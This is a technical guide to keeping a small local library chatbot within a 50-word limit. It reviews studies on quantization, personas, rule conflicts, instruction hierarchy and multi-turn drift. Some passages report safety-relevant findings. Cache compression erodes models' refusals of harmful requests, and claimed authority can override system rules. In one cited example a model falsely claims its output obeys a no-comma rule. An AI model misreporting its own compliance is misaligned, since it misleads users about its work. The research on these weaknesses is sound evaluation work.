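In "thinking mode", Qwen3.5-4B and some other small models write hidden reasoning before a reply. The reply then depends on both that reasoning and the prompt. The model can reread the rules, draft an answer and shorten it, so thinking may help it keep to a length limit. But when Akinfaderin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B count the words in its draft, its average error in length barely changed. That older model had no thinking mode, so a newer model that has one may benefit more from drafting.

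The published scores don't show how much thinking helps Qwen3.5-4B follow instructions. The model thinks by default, and two of the competitors in Qwen's table have "Thinking" in their names, so its 89.8 on IFEval probably comes from thinking mode. The model card doesn't specify the mode or give a second score with thinking off. Artificial Analysis reports scores only for the thinking versions. Liquid AI did test Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, but that model is older and smaller, so its lower scores don't show what thinking adds. An operator who switches thinking off can't assume the model will comply as well as the 89.8 suggests.

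The evidence on how many tokens thinking uses is clearer. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5-4B produced about 240 million tokens on the company's tests, while the largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, produced 86 million. The small models apparently make up for some of their weakness by writing much more.

Liquid AI measured Qwen3-1.7B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits, at 62 tokens per second on a laptop processor. At that speed, a 50-word answer takes a little over a second. If the model first wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a reader at a library terminal would wait another 16 seconds. A 4-billion-parameter model on the same laptop would probably be slower.

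For short factual answers, it makes sense to test the model with thinking off first and turn thinking on only if compliance is too low. In Qwen3.5, the operator turns it off by setting `enable_thinking` to false in the chat template options. The older Qwen3 models also responded to "/nothink" in the prompt, but Qwen3.5 doesn't officially support that. A fair comparison should also change the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, because Qwen recommends 1.0 with thinking and 0.7 without for general tasks.

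### Compressing the weights

Most people who run a small model on their own computer use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Model makers typically release weights at 16 bits each. A 4-bit copy stores each weight as one of 16 levels and takes about a quarter to a third of the space, including the extra data needed to convert the levels back into weights.

llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, does this in blocks. Its simplest 4-bit format takes 32 weights at a time and stores one scale $s$ for the block. It then replaces each weight $w$ with a whole number $q$ between −8 and 7:

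$$q = \text{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q.$$

The model calculates with $\hat{w}$ in place of $w$. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.23 is stored as 2 and used as 0.2. Each extra bit halves the distance between levels and therefore the typical error. Newer formats, which have a K in their names, fit the weights more closely by grouping them into blocks of 256 with several scales per block.

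Kurt compared 13 of these formats on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives strict prompt-level IFEval scores for some of them.

| Format | Nominal bits | File size | IFEval, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (full precision) | 16 | 15.0 GiB | 73.8 |
| Q8_0 | 8 | 7.9 GiB | 73.2 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 5.3 GiB | 73.4 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 4.6 GiB | 73.8 |
| Q4_0 | 4 | 4.3 GiB | 71.3 |
| Q3_K_M | 3 | 3.7 GiB | 71.2 |
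| Q3_K_S | 3 | 3.4 GiB | 68.0 |

*Results from Kurt; each score has a standard error of about 2 points.*

The model passed 399 of 541 prompts both at full precision and in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M, which takes less than a third of the space. It passed seven more in another 4-bit format, Q4_K_S, almost certainly by luck. Only the smallest file had a drop that is hard to explain by chance, and it also scored lower on school maths problems and general knowledge. For a model of this size, 4-bit weights probably worsen instruction following little or not at all.

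In Kurt's tests, compression also seems to have changed the model's formatting habits in ways that didn't show up in its IFEval scores. The maths test, GSM8K, shows the model five worked examples before each problem. Kurt scored the answers once for having the right number anywhere and once for also using the expected format. Q4_K_M got 77.4% of the numbers right, about the same as the 77.6% at full precision. But the share of answers that were both correct and in the expected format fell from 24.6% to 14.5%, and in one of the 5-bit versions it rose to 37.7%. These differences are too large to be chance. If Mira's prompt relies on sample answers to convey a format or a length, the library should test it on the compressed copy it will run.

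Compression can also reduce accuracy more in smaller models. *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models of several sizes in llama.cpp. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 60.8% at full precision to 52.8% at 4 bits and 46.5% at 3 bits. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 89% at 5, 4 and 3 bits. The tests didn't include instruction following, so it is only a reasonable guess that a 1-billion-parameter model would lose more on IFEval than Kurt's 8-billion-parameter model did.

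Even so, Song and colleagues found that a larger model at low precision consistently beats a smaller one at high precision, down to about 3.5 bits per weight. In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits scored 85.5% on GSM8K, far above the 1.5-billion-parameter model at full precision.

Suppose the library's computer has 8 GB of memory to spare. Qwen3.5-4B at 16 bits would fill all of it, because each of its 4 billion weights takes two bytes. Artificial Analysis estimates that Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits needs about 6 GB, so it is the better choice. If the computer has only 4 GB to spare, the 4B model at 4 bits, which takes about 3 GB, is a better first choice than a 1.7-billion-parameter model at full precision.

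### Compressing the attention cache

Software can compress the attention cache, also called the KV cache, as well as the weights. When a model processes a token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value, which the model uses to retrieve information from that token when it processes later ones. The cache stores these lists so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Mira's instructions affect the reply through this cache, so rounding errors there can distort the instructions even if the weights are untouched.

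In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) measured the effect of rounding only the KV cache of Qwen2.5-7B, leaving the weights at 16 bits.

| Cache precision | IFEval, strict |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 69.5 |
| 8 bits | 59.9 |
| 7 bits | 31.1 |
| 6 bits | 16.8 |
| 4 bits | 16.6 |

The collapse below 8 bits is certain, but the size of the drop at 8 bits is less so. For the 7-bit test, the researchers ran the 16-bit model again in a new session, and it scored 64.0 instead of 69.5. That gap between two supposedly identical runs is more than half as large as the drop from 16 to 8 bits. The drop is also the net result of changes in both directions. Of the 376 prompts that passed at 16 bits, 87 failed at 8 bits, while 35 that had failed at 16 bits passed.

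Qwen2.5-7B is also unusually fragile. The researchers measured how well 11 models predict ordinary text with a compressed cache. At 6 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6.5 to about 1,800, while the other ten models' perplexity barely changed. Llama-3.1-8B was still close to normal at 4 bits.

However, compression can change a model's behaviour even when it barely affects text prediction. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, yet it complied with 15% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Llama-3.1-8B complied with fewer than 1%. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou ran IFEval only on Qwen2.5-7B, so their results don't show how well the sturdier models would keep a length limit.

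The fragility arises because the rounding method in the IFEval test uses a single scale for each token in each layer, and one extreme value can stretch that scale. If a token's values run from −100 to 155, 8 bits give steps of 1, while 6 bits give steps of about 4. At 6 bits, a value of 1.5 becomes 0, along with everything else that small. In Qwen2.5-7B, most of the damage happens in the first layer. Keeping the first two of its 28 layers at 16 bits and compressing the rest to 4 reduced the share of refusals it lost from 90% to 2%.

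According to the paper, Hugging Face's software and vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, round the cache with the one-scale-per-token method in production. The researchers simulated this method by rounding the numbers and converting them straight back to 16 bits. Real software can do worse than the simulation. When they tested vLLM's own two 8-bit options on Qwen2.5-7B with 100 harmful requests, one lost 7% of the refusals and the other 30%, compared with 0.2% for simulated 8-bit rounding on a larger set. The study didn't test llama.cpp's cache formats.

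There is usually no need to risk compressing the cache for a chatbot like Mira. In Qwen3.5-4B, only 8 of the 32 layers use ordinary attention, and the dimensions on the model card imply a cache of about 32 KB per token at 16 bits. Fifty turns of 150 tokens each would take about 0.25 GB. An 8-bit cache would save half of that, which is very little next to 3 GB of weights. Compression makes more sense for a service that handles very long documents or many users at once, and an operator who compresses the cache should check again afterwards that the model keeps to the length limit.

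### Batches and small differences

A busy server often processes several users' requests together in a batch because this is faster than handling them one by one. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found that with one common kind of compression, a reply can depend on the other requests in the batch as well as on its own conversation.

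Researchers gave six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters 500 questions, each with a correct answer and a made-up one to choose between. When the models were compressed with LLM.int8(), the 8-bit method built into Hugging Face's Transformers library, regrouping the questions into different batches changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of a model's choices. In two models, regrouping changed more choices than compression did.

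Rearranging changed at most 0.6% of choices at 16 bits and at most 0.4% with NF4, a 4-bit method. NF4 was more stable than the 8-bit LLM.int8() because it compresses only the weights. LLM.int8() also rounds the model's intermediate results, which can turn tiny numerical differences between batches into different answers. When the researchers kept the intermediate results at 16 bits, the effect disappeared. Abbas and colleagues didn't test llama.cpp, which also rounds intermediate results in some of its calculations, according to Kurt.

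Written replies change even more than choices. In the study, SmolLM2-1.7B answered 520 harmful requests in batches of eight, first in the original order and then shuffled. At 16 bits, 92% of the replies were identical both times, compared with only 4% under LLM.int8(). A reply of 49 words in one batch could easily be 53 in another, though the study didn't measure length.

The averages varied much less than the individual replies. In the same test, 15 replies were refusals only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled order, so the overall refusal rate moved by one percentage point. Batch effects are therefore unlikely to change a model's compliance rate much, but they can easily change which of two models or prompts scores higher when the gap is a point or two (one point on IFEval is five or six prompts).

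The scoring method can matter far more than that. On one set of questions, compressing SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits seemed to raise its accuracy by 9.8 points when Abbas and colleagues scored each answer separately, but to lower it by 13.6 points when the model had to pick a lettered option.

An operator can use the published scores to narrow the choice to two or three models, ignoring gaps of a few points, and then test those on real questions. The test should use the same compressed file, thinking setting and software as the live service. If the service will handle several readers at once, the operator should also send the test questions in batches.

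## Personas, other rules and users who ask for more

A model that reliably keeps to 50 words when that is its only rule can still break the limit often in a real prompt. Mira's prompt also asks for a character, a friendly tone and a particular language, and readers will sometimes want things that don't fit in 50 words.

### What a persona costs

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same requests with and without a persona. They based each pair of requests on a real conversation in which a user had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and then a task. Both requests in a pair included the same one to three rules that a program could check, such as a word count, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. Each model answered about 1,340 pairs.

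The table shows how often a reply kept every rule in the request.

| Model | No persona | Persona | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | −25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | −27 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.3% | 53.2% | −27 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 84.5% | 55.6% | −29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | −20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | −29 |
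| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | −30 |

*Results from Ji and colleagues.*

Length limits were among the rules with the largest drops in compliance, along with required and forbidden words. These rules all govern the body of the reply. Compliance dropped less for rules about its outer structure, such as adding a title.

In one example, a user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a "13th-month salary" in German text, and banned commas from the response. Without a persona, the model wrote only the pattern and passed. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, an explanation and a closing note. Together, these contained four commas, though the model said in the note that the pattern had none. Analysts usually explain their work, and the model did so despite the rule. A friendly library assistant usually says hello and offers further help, but Mira's length limit leaves no room for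 that.

Ji and colleagues also pooled about 33,000 checks of individual rules and calculated an odds ratio. If $p_0$ is the chance of keeping a rule without a persona and $p_1$ the chance with one, the ratio is

$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

The estimated odds ratio was 0.124. Taken literally, this means a rule that a model keeps 90% of the time without a persona (odds of 9 to 1) would hold only 53% of the time with one. The table shows a smaller drop. For Qwen3.5-9B, the odds of keeping every rule fell from about 4.1 to 1.1, a ratio of 0.28. A regression that accounts for task difficulty tends to give more extreme ratios than the raw percentages, which may explain the gap. The percentages are easier to plan with.

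The persona replies were also longer, but length explains very little of the drop in compliance across all the rules together. Adding reply length to the calculation moved the odds ratio only from 0.124 to 0.127. This is little comfort for Mira, because under a word limit the extra length is itself the violation.

The loss will probably be smaller in the library. In this study, Qwen3.5-4B's replies averaged 757 words, most of the roles were experts whose job is to explain things, and the role was in the user's message. The eight models started between 75% and 89%, yet all of them ended between 52% and 60%, perhaps because a few kinds of rule fail almost every time under a persona, whatever the model. The way the persona requests were written could also have caused part of the loss.

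Personas improved the content. A judge model scored replies for expert depth on a five-point scale, and Qwen3.5-4B rose from 2.6 to 3.6 with a persona. But among pairs of replies with similar lengths, the Qwen models' average gain was about half as large. Much of the benefit came from longer replies, which a 50-word limit doesn't allow. Mira's persona can still set a tone, but it probably won't make the answers much more expert.

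### Characters in the system prompt

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) put the persona in the system prompt, as Mira's operator does. They gave seven models eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, and compared each character with the same model without a persona. Three of the models were small: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron.

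On IFBench, the test of unfamiliar rules, models with a persona were less accurate overall. They also did worse at first on general instructions, such as converting a decimal number to binary. The IFBench result is more reliable, because the general instructions were scored by a judge model that agreed with a human rater only slightly more often than chance. The persona prompt may have worsened the results because it included the instruction to "elaborate where appropriate", which conflicts with any rule that keeps a reply short.

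The two studies disagree about how model size affects the gap between persona and no persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the gap narrows in larger models, but in Ji and colleagues' four Qwen3.5 models it widened slightly, from 25 points in the smallest to 29 in the largest. It is therefore unclear whether a persona reduces a small model's performance more than a large one's, so an operator should run the test questions with and without the persona.

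Personas also fade over long conversations. In conversations of more than 100 exchanges, a model's replies in character gradually came to resemble its replies without a persona. The characters had weakened measurably by the seventh exchange when the user asked ordinary questions, such as how to make shortbread, but only near the end when the user interviewed the character about itself.

As their personas faded, the models caught up with their no-persona versions at following general instructions. The two also converged on IFBench in long conversations about ordinary questions, but because the no-persona versions got worse. Models drift from the length limit in a similar way.

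### Writing a persona that uses fewer words

The opening "Hello! I'm Mira, and I'd be delighted to help you with that today" uses 13 words, a quarter of Mira's allowance, and contains no information about beekeeping.

In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had models rewrite real users' messages in the style of invented people. This differs from answering questions, but it does test how well models follow descriptions of style. The rewritten messages were longer than the originals when the invented person liked to write at length, but barely shorter when the person preferred short messages. If replies behave the same way, describing Mira as "a woman of few words" won't replace a numeric length limit.

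Doan and colleagues also had trouble with overdone style. Applying a person's quirks to only a quarter of the messages had no consistent effect. An explicit limit of two stylistic touches per message, counting greetings, sign-offs, emoji and the like together, worked better. A list of separate style settings (one for punctuation, one for emoji and so on) also conveyed a style better than a sentence or two of description, according to a judge model.

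For Mira, this suggests replacing "friendly" with a more specific instruction, such as "Use a warm tone, with no greeting or sign-off." This still asks for friendliness but rules out the most common ways it adds words. However, it also adds a rule to the prompt, which has its own drawbacks.

### How rules add up

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes an experiment in which Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten checkable rules at once. With one rule, it kept the rule 94% of the time. With ten, it kept each rule 85% of the time on average but kept all ten in only 21% of replies. This is close to what one would expect if the failures were independent:

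$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.20.$$

So most of the collapse is just multiplication. The rest comes from each rule becoming a little less reliable as the others arrive.

Ordinary rules are a poor way to measure that second effect, because they interfere with each other. In an example Kutomanov gives from code writing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines to 79 characters in 97% of cases when this was the only rule, but in 2% when five other style rules also applied. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. Some of the other rules may well have made the lines longer, which would have made the limit harder to meet regardless of the number of rules.

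To separate the two, Kutomanov used rules that can't interfere with each other. He gave GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024, a meaningless sequence of words and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. A program checked 642,430 replacements. Under the easiest conditions, the model could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19.

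He expressed the cost of extra rules in logits, where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each doubling of the list lowered the logit by about 0.43. The effect of this on the success rate depends heavily on the starting point:

| Success rate before | After doubling the number of rules |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 72% |

*Calculated from Kutomanov's estimate for GPT-4o mini.*

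A word swap is much simpler than a length limit, and adding rules could have a larger or smaller effect on a small open-weight model. But if the pattern carries over, going from three rules to six would hardly affect a model that almost never breaks the limit, while noticeably hurting one that already breaks it in a fifth of replies. Operators whose models often break the limit would therefore benefit most from a shorter prompt.

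The code example matters more for Mira than the total number of rules. "Answer in the user's language" uses no extra words in most languages, but "Always give the shelf number, mention the opening hours and invite the reader to ask at the desk" could take up 25 of the 50 words allowed. Before adding a rule like that, the librarian can try writing a few answers by hand. If a person can't fit a useful answer into 50 words while following every rule, a small model won't either.

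The order of the rules probably matters less in such a short prompt. In Kutomanov's test, compliance was about equal for the first eight rules and fell only for much later ones. Other researchers he reviews found that the direction of the effect varies by model. When asked to include a list of words in a text, GPT-4 included the early words more often, while Llama 3 8B included the late ones more often. Another group found that models of several sizes did better with the hardest rule first. If the model keeps breaking the length limit, moving that rule and running the test again takes little effort.

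### Repeating the rule at the end

A common remedy is to repeat the rule just before the model replies. Mittal (2026) tested this in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* with three models, the smallest probably Llama-3.3-70B. The prompts combined a checkable rule with another task, such as answering trivia questions, solving maths problems or summarizing a news article.

The models followed 86–89% of the rules without the extra work and 67–72% when they also had to solve five maths problems. Mittal then put the rule under a heading in capital letters and ended the prompt with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." Compliance rose to 90–100% under every kind of extra work.

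However, the emphasized version of the prompt also gave the model one fewer task. The ordinary version contained a complete request from IFEval, such as writing an essay in capital letters, followed by the extra work. The emphasized version kept only the rule from that request and dropped the essay. This difference could account for some of the improvement, and it might also explain why compliance was often higher than it had been without any extra work.

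A second experiment gives a fairer test because it compared prompts with and without the reminder. The reminder raised compliance by only 1.7 to 5.8 points on average, depending on the model. Individual comparisons, each based on around ten prompts, ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20. The prompts had up to five rules, and one general reminder may not do much for any single rule. When there was only one rule, compliance was already close to 100%, so the reminder could add little.

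The extra work barely reduced compliance with word limits in the first place. When it was a single maths problem, compliance stayed the same in two models and fell by 6 points in the third. But there were only six such prompts, and IFEval's word rules include minimums, which extra work makes easier to meet.

A short reminder such as "At most 50 words" is still worth trying, since it adds only a few tokens. Mittal recommends a reminder for each rule when there are several, and this one covers the length limit. The reminder's position also matters. In these tests, it was the last thing the model read before replying, whereas the end of Mira's system prompt comes before the reader's question. To match this, the library's software would have to add the reminder after each question, which becomes more important as conversations get longer.

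### When a reader asks for an essay

Suppose the system prompt limits replies to 50 words and a user types "Write me a full essay on the Peasants' Revolt." A full essay won't fit in 50 words, so the model has to break one of the two instructions.

In principle, the system prompt should take precedence over a user's request for a longer answer. The operator is responsible for the service, and a length limit has little effect if any user can cancel it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) traces the idea to a 2024 paper, *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which proposed training models to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over text returned by tools such as web search.

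*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) includes a finer scheme in its instructions for a judge model that decides whether a reply broke a rule. The scheme gives each rule a level of authority. Users can't override the stronger rules. Other rules are defaults that a user can override by asking explicitly. Hints in the context can also override the weakest rules, called guidelines. A library could write Mira's limit in any of these ways.

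| Kind of limit | Possible wording | "Write me a full essay" | "I'm new to beekeeping and want to understand it properly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | "Answer in at most 50 words, even if the reader asks for more." | 50 words or fewer | 50 words or fewer |
| Default | "Answer in at most 50 words unless the reader asks for a longer answer." | Longer | 50 words or fewer |
| Guideline | "Keep answers short, usually under 50 words." | Longer | Possibly longer |

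Mira's current prompt doesn't specify which kind of limit it sets. Under this scheme, system instructions outrank user instructions, so a plain "at most 50 words" counts as fixed.

Models don't apply this order reliably. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, who gave six models conflicting instructions about format. GPT-4o obeyed the higher-priority instruction 47.0% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20.3%. Their successors may well do better, but these were leading models of their time, so it would be unwise to assume that a small model gets this right.

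*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* also mentions evidence that models respond more to social cues, such as a claim to authority or expertise, than to formal markers of priority. A user who writes "I'm the head librarian and I need the long version" might therefore get a longer answer when a plain request would not. Breaking a length limit only puts a long answer on a small screen, but the same weakness would matter much more for a rule that protects private information.

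The chat template can add to the uncertainty. Gemma 3 has no system role, so no marker separates the library's limit from the reader's first request.

Readers can also loosen the limit without mentioning length. "Explain photosynthesis like a professor" gives the model a new role in the user's message, a situation Ji and colleagues tested, and a professor's explanation is usually long. The library's test questions should include requests like this as well as ones that ask for an essay outright.

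### Holding the limit or giving way

Whether Mira should give way depends on why the limit exists. If the terminal can show only 50 words, a longer answer is useless to the reader, so Mira should keep to the limit. The same applies if the computer is slow and a longer answer would keep other readers waiting. But if the library chose 50 words because most people prefer short answers, a reader who asks for more doesn't share that preference, and holding to the limit defeats its purpose.

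Some answers also lose their value when shortened. Someone who asks for a translation of a paragraph needs the whole paragraph, and someone who asks how to renew a library card needs every step. But a 50-word summary of an essay can still be useful if it's clearly only a summary.

A fixed limit works better when the prompt tells the model what to do with requests that don't fit. For example:

"Answer in at most 50 words, even if the reader asks for more. If that is too short, give the main point and offer to continue."

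The user can then get a longer explanation in parts, each within the limit. The offer to continue takes up a few words of each reply, and the model has to pick up where it left off, but neither the length limit nor the user's request is ignored.

If the limit is a default, the exception should have a limit too:

"Answer briefly, in at most 50 words. If the reader asks for a longer answer, use at most 200 words."

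Without the second number, "longer" could mean 80 words or 1,500. The operator also has to raise the token cap. In English, 200 words take about 250 to 333 tokens, so a cap chosen for 50-word replies would cut off the longer answers that the exception allows.

The exception means the model has to decide which limit applies before it can follow either. Kutomanov describes a benchmark of long, realistic prompts, some with "if..., then..." rules, on which even the best model fully followed fewer than 30%. Mira's prompt has only one condition, so it should be far easier, but a small model could still apply the longer limit to "Tell me about beekeeping". The number 200 might also make ordinary answers longer, since Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that a generous cap can act partly as a target.

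A length limit is also a clumsy way to control what Mira writes about. Some libraries won't want a chatbot to write students' essays at any length, and their prompts should say so with a rule such as "Don't write essays. Suggest books on the topic instead." The model can follow that rule comfortably within 50 words, and the reader gets a clearer answer than a 50-word essay.

Before choosing a version, the library can try each one on perhaps 20 ordinary questions and 20 requests for a longer answer, including a few that only hint at wanting one. The ordinary questions show whether the exception has made everyday answers longer, and the requests show whether it works when it should. Testing only the requests would miss longer everyday answers, which are the more serious mistake because most readers will never ask for an essay.

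## Keeping the limit through a long conversation

A test on separate questions covers only the first reply of each conversation. Readers often ask follow-up questions, and even a low failure rate adds up. Suppose Mira keeps to 50 words in 95% of replies and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that all 20 replies in a conversation comply is then

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

For a 95% chance of 20 compliant replies, Mira would have to comply 99.7% of the time.

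In practice, failures aren't independent, and this changes the figure a lot. Some readers ask only about opening hours and others ask what caused the First World War, so long replies cluster in certain conversations. If Mira complied 99% of the time in nine conversations out of ten and 59% of the time in the tenth, average compliance would still be 95%, but about 74% of 20-reply conversations would have no violation. A long reply also stays in the model's input, where it may make the next one longer. Compliance can also drift downward as the conversation gets longer. If it fell evenly from 95% in the first reply to 85% in the twentieth, only 12% of conversations would have no violation. Testing single replies can't distinguish between these patterns.

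### Fifty turns with the same rule

*SEQUOR* provides the most detailed evidence on drift in small models. To build it, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues used a model to extract rules from real chats and kept 1,446 of them, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "Write 2 paragraphs". They removed rules that models tend to satisfy without being told and rules on which judge models disagreed.

The test uses 200 invented users with 50 questions each. In the simplest version, the user's first message states one rule, which applies to all 50 replies. Other versions give three rules at once, add rules along the way, or replace old rules with new ones. The seven versions add up to 1,400 conversations. Ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were tested. Each model wrote all its own replies, so its earlier mistakes stayed in the conversation. A judge model decided whether each reply followed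 every rule in force at that point.

With one rule, average accuracy fell by 26 percentage points between the first reply and the fiftieth. It fell by 38 points with three rules given at once and by 63 points when the three rules were added one at a time. Part of the 63-point drop is due to the added rules rather than drift, because the model had to follow only one rule in the first reply but all three in the last.

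| Model | One rule | Three rules at once | Three rules, ten turns apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −12.5 | −28.5 | −71.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −54.5 | −62.0 | −93.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −40.0 | −54.5 | −78.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −30.0 | −44.5 | −72.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −16.0 | −33.0 | −50.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −10.5 | −24.4 | −40.0 |
| Average of all 11 models | −26.1 | −37.5 | −65.4 |

*Change in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50, in percentage points. The 63-point average in the text also covers a version that added rules every five turns.*

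The two 4-billion-parameter models behaved very differently. By turn 50, Gemma 3 4B kept its single rule in at most 45.5% of conversations, and all three of the added rules in at most 6.5%. These are upper bounds because they assume accuracy started at 100%. Qwen3-4B lost only 12.5 points with one rule, about as much as a Qwen model almost 60 times its size. Neither small model recovered much towards the end, since the gap between its best and worst turns was only slightly larger than the gap between its first and last. Since size doesn't explain the difference between the two, model family is a better guide for an operator worried about long conversations. A newer Gemma may do better, but *SEQUOR* didn't test one.

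The judge was right about 94% of the time on sample replies, and its errors were lopsided. It rejected 11.5% of good replies but accepted only 0.7% of bad ones. If the true compliance rate is $p$, the judge reports about

$$0.883\,p + 0.007\,(1-p),$$

so a reported fall of 26 points means a real fall of about 30. The judge is less trustworthy on word counts. Language models count words badly, and the sample replies came from models that had orders either to keep the rule or to break it, so few of them were probably close calls.

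Mira's conversations would also be much shorter in tokens. A 50-turn conversation with one rule averaged about 27,000 tokens for Gemma 3 4B and 42,000 for Qwen3-4B, or 540 and 840 per turn. At 150 tokens per turn, Mira would reach turn 50 with about as much text as Gemma had at turn 14. Mira should drift more slowly than these models did if drift depends on the amount of text, but short replies won't help if it depends on the number of turns.

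The rules in *SEQUOR* came in user messages, whereas Mira's are in a system prompt. Evidence on system prompts comes from voice assistants. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 model configurations a system prompt with a step-by-step procedure, such as handling an insurance claim, and had simulated users interrupt. A judge compared each reply with one from GPT-4o Audio. For 24 of the other 26 configurations, the judge became less likely to prefer their replies as the conversation went on.

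The decline was about 3.3 times as steep for open-weight models, which included Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Their log-odds of winning fell by an average of 0.053 per user message. At that rate, a model that won half its comparisons at the start would win about 31% 15 messages later. These scores compare two models' progress through a procedure, so they don't give a compliance rate for Mira. But given these results, moving a rule to the system prompt is unlikely to prevent drift.

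### Less attention to the prompt

One explanation is that the prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. To produce each token, an attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If all tokens had equal weight, a prompt of $n_s$ tokens followed by $n_h$ tokens of conversation would get a share of

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_h}.$$

Mira's prompt is about 25 tokens long. Its share would be 14% after one turn of 150 tokens and 0.8% after 20 turns.

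Real attention heads don't weight tokens equally, and some may pick out instructions wherever they are. However, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a strong decline in attention to the system prompt when two chatbots, each with its own system prompt, talked to each other. They proposed this decline as the cause of drift and designed split-softmax to counter it by increasing the weight on the system prompt while the model generates text. Split-softmax gave a better trade-off between stability and general performance than two other methods. That supports their explanation, although extra attention to the prompt could help even if something else caused the drift.

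In some *SEQUOR* conversations, the user cancelled the old rule and stated a new one. Each time, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so a long history evidently doesn't stop a model from following a newly stated rule. Accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first turn, perhaps because the history now contained cancelled rules and replies that obeyed them.

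The distance between an instruction and the answer can matter even within a single reply. In an experiment described in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), researchers forced a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to keep thinking before it answered. The more often they did this, the less well it followed its instructions. The model had no earlier replies to copy, so the added text between the instructions and the answer is a plausible cause. This is also a reason to keep a reasoning model's thinking short.

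### Copying earlier replies

Another explanation is that the model copies its own replies, so that one answer over the limit becomes an example for the next.

In *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the rules at the top of the input and varied how much of the history Mistral-7B could see. The model's score for following the rules was 6.63 with all its earlier replies and 7.89 with none. This fits the copying explanation, but deleting the replies also shortened the input, so less competition for attention could have produced the gain.

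A cleaner test would keep the history long but fill it with good replies. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversations, comes close because people had checked the earlier replies for errors. Scores stayed about level as the number of turns increased, and the paper suggests that models can use the good replies as examples. The conversations were short, though. In *IHBench*, the earlier replies came from a script that another model had checked, and performance still fell. Models copying their own mistakes can therefore explain only part of the drift.

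If copying were the main cause, replies might also grow steadily longer, with each overshoot leading to a bigger one. Some studies find this and others don't. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of emotional conversations, an untuned model's replies grew from 78 to 161 characters over eight turns, but the simulated users also became more difficult. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), models received a question in pieces, and their attempted answers shrank from an average of 86 characters to 57 by the tenth attempt. In the real conversations that *ThoughtTrace* (2026) collected, length varied enormously at every turn and depended only weakly on the turn number.

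These studies describe how models normally reply and don't test whether they keep to a limit, but they suggest that replies don't automatically get longer as a conversation goes on. The user's request probably affects length more than the number of turns does. Logging the word count of each of Mira's replies would show whether they lengthen gradually or only jump when a reader asks a harder question.

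### Knowing the rule and breaking it

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) used a benchmark called DriftBench to test whether models that break a rule have forgotten it. Seven models developed research proposals from briefs that each contained five to eight firm rules, such as limits on resources. Over six turns, a simulated user made requests like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the rules in a copy of the conversation. The original conversation continued without this exchange, so the question couldn't act as a reminder.

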